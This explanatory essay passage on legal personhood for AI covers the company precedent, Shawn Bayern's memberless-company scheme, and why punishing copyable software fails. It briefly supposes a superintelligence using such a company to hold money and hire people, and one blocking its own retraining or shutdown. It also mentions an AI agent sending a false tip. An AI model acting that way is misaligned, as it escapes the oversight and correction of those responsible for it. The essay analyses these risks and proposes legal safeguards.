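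Companies are a precedent for treating a machine as a legal person. Medieval guilds and religious institutions used legal personality so that their property and obligations could outlast their members. Joint-stock companies later used it to limit what investors could lose. Neither use depended on believing that a company had a mind, so a machine wouldn't need one either. But limited liability encourages investment by moving part of the risk to creditors and victims, and courts sometimes have to set it aside when owners use a company to commit fraud. Similarly, if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured cyclist to sue the car, which owns nothing and so couldn't pay damages.

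A legislature could require each electronic person to hold money or insurance so that victims would have someone to sue. Requiring the same of the manufacturer would achieve this without creating a new kind of person. Commerce doesn't depend on legal personhood for software either, because software can already make contracts on its owner's behalf.

The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that machines might acquire most of the powers of a legal person without any new law. His proposal, set out in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), uses the limited liability company, a flexible American form of business:

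1. A person founds a company and is its only member.
2. The founding agreement commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The founder leaves, and nobody takes their place.

The company still exists without members, so it can own a bank account and rent computers under the program's control. Under a widely used model statute, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that the founding agreement can override this default. Other lawyers doubt that a court would agree, since legislatures wrote these statutes for groups of people. A court could also decide that whoever set the company up remains responsible for it. The proposal matters because a pure machine superintelligence might not need to be recognized as a person if it could act through an ordinary company. A legislature could prevent this by requiring every company to have a human or human-controlled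 member at all times.

### Punishing a system that can be copied

A party that answers for its actions must also bear consequences, and most human punishments make little sense for software. A prison sentence hurts because it takes away part of the prisoner's only life. If a court switched off one of 10,000 identical agents, the other 9,999 would keep running, and the owner could restore the missing one from a backup. It would also be hard to say which agent was guilty, because although only one sent the false tip, any other copy might well have sent it in the same situation.

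A fine could deter a superintelligence that had its own uses for money, but only if it owned some. Any property that courts could take away would also let it hire people and buy computers. Companies respond to fines because their shareholders and managers dislike losing money. A company without members, run by a program, has neither, so the program would respond only if it had been designed to avoid losing money.

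*From Slaves to Synths?* cites writers who suggest that robot criminals could be reprogrammed or destroyed. Retraining would be far more effective than rehabilitating people, because it could correct every copy at once. Anthropic did something similar when it changed Claude's training after the incidents. But this resembles a product recall more than a punishment, and it depends on a developer who is able and willing to do it. If a superintelligence could prevent people from retraining it or cutting off its chips, a court could still find it guilty but could not enforce the sentence.
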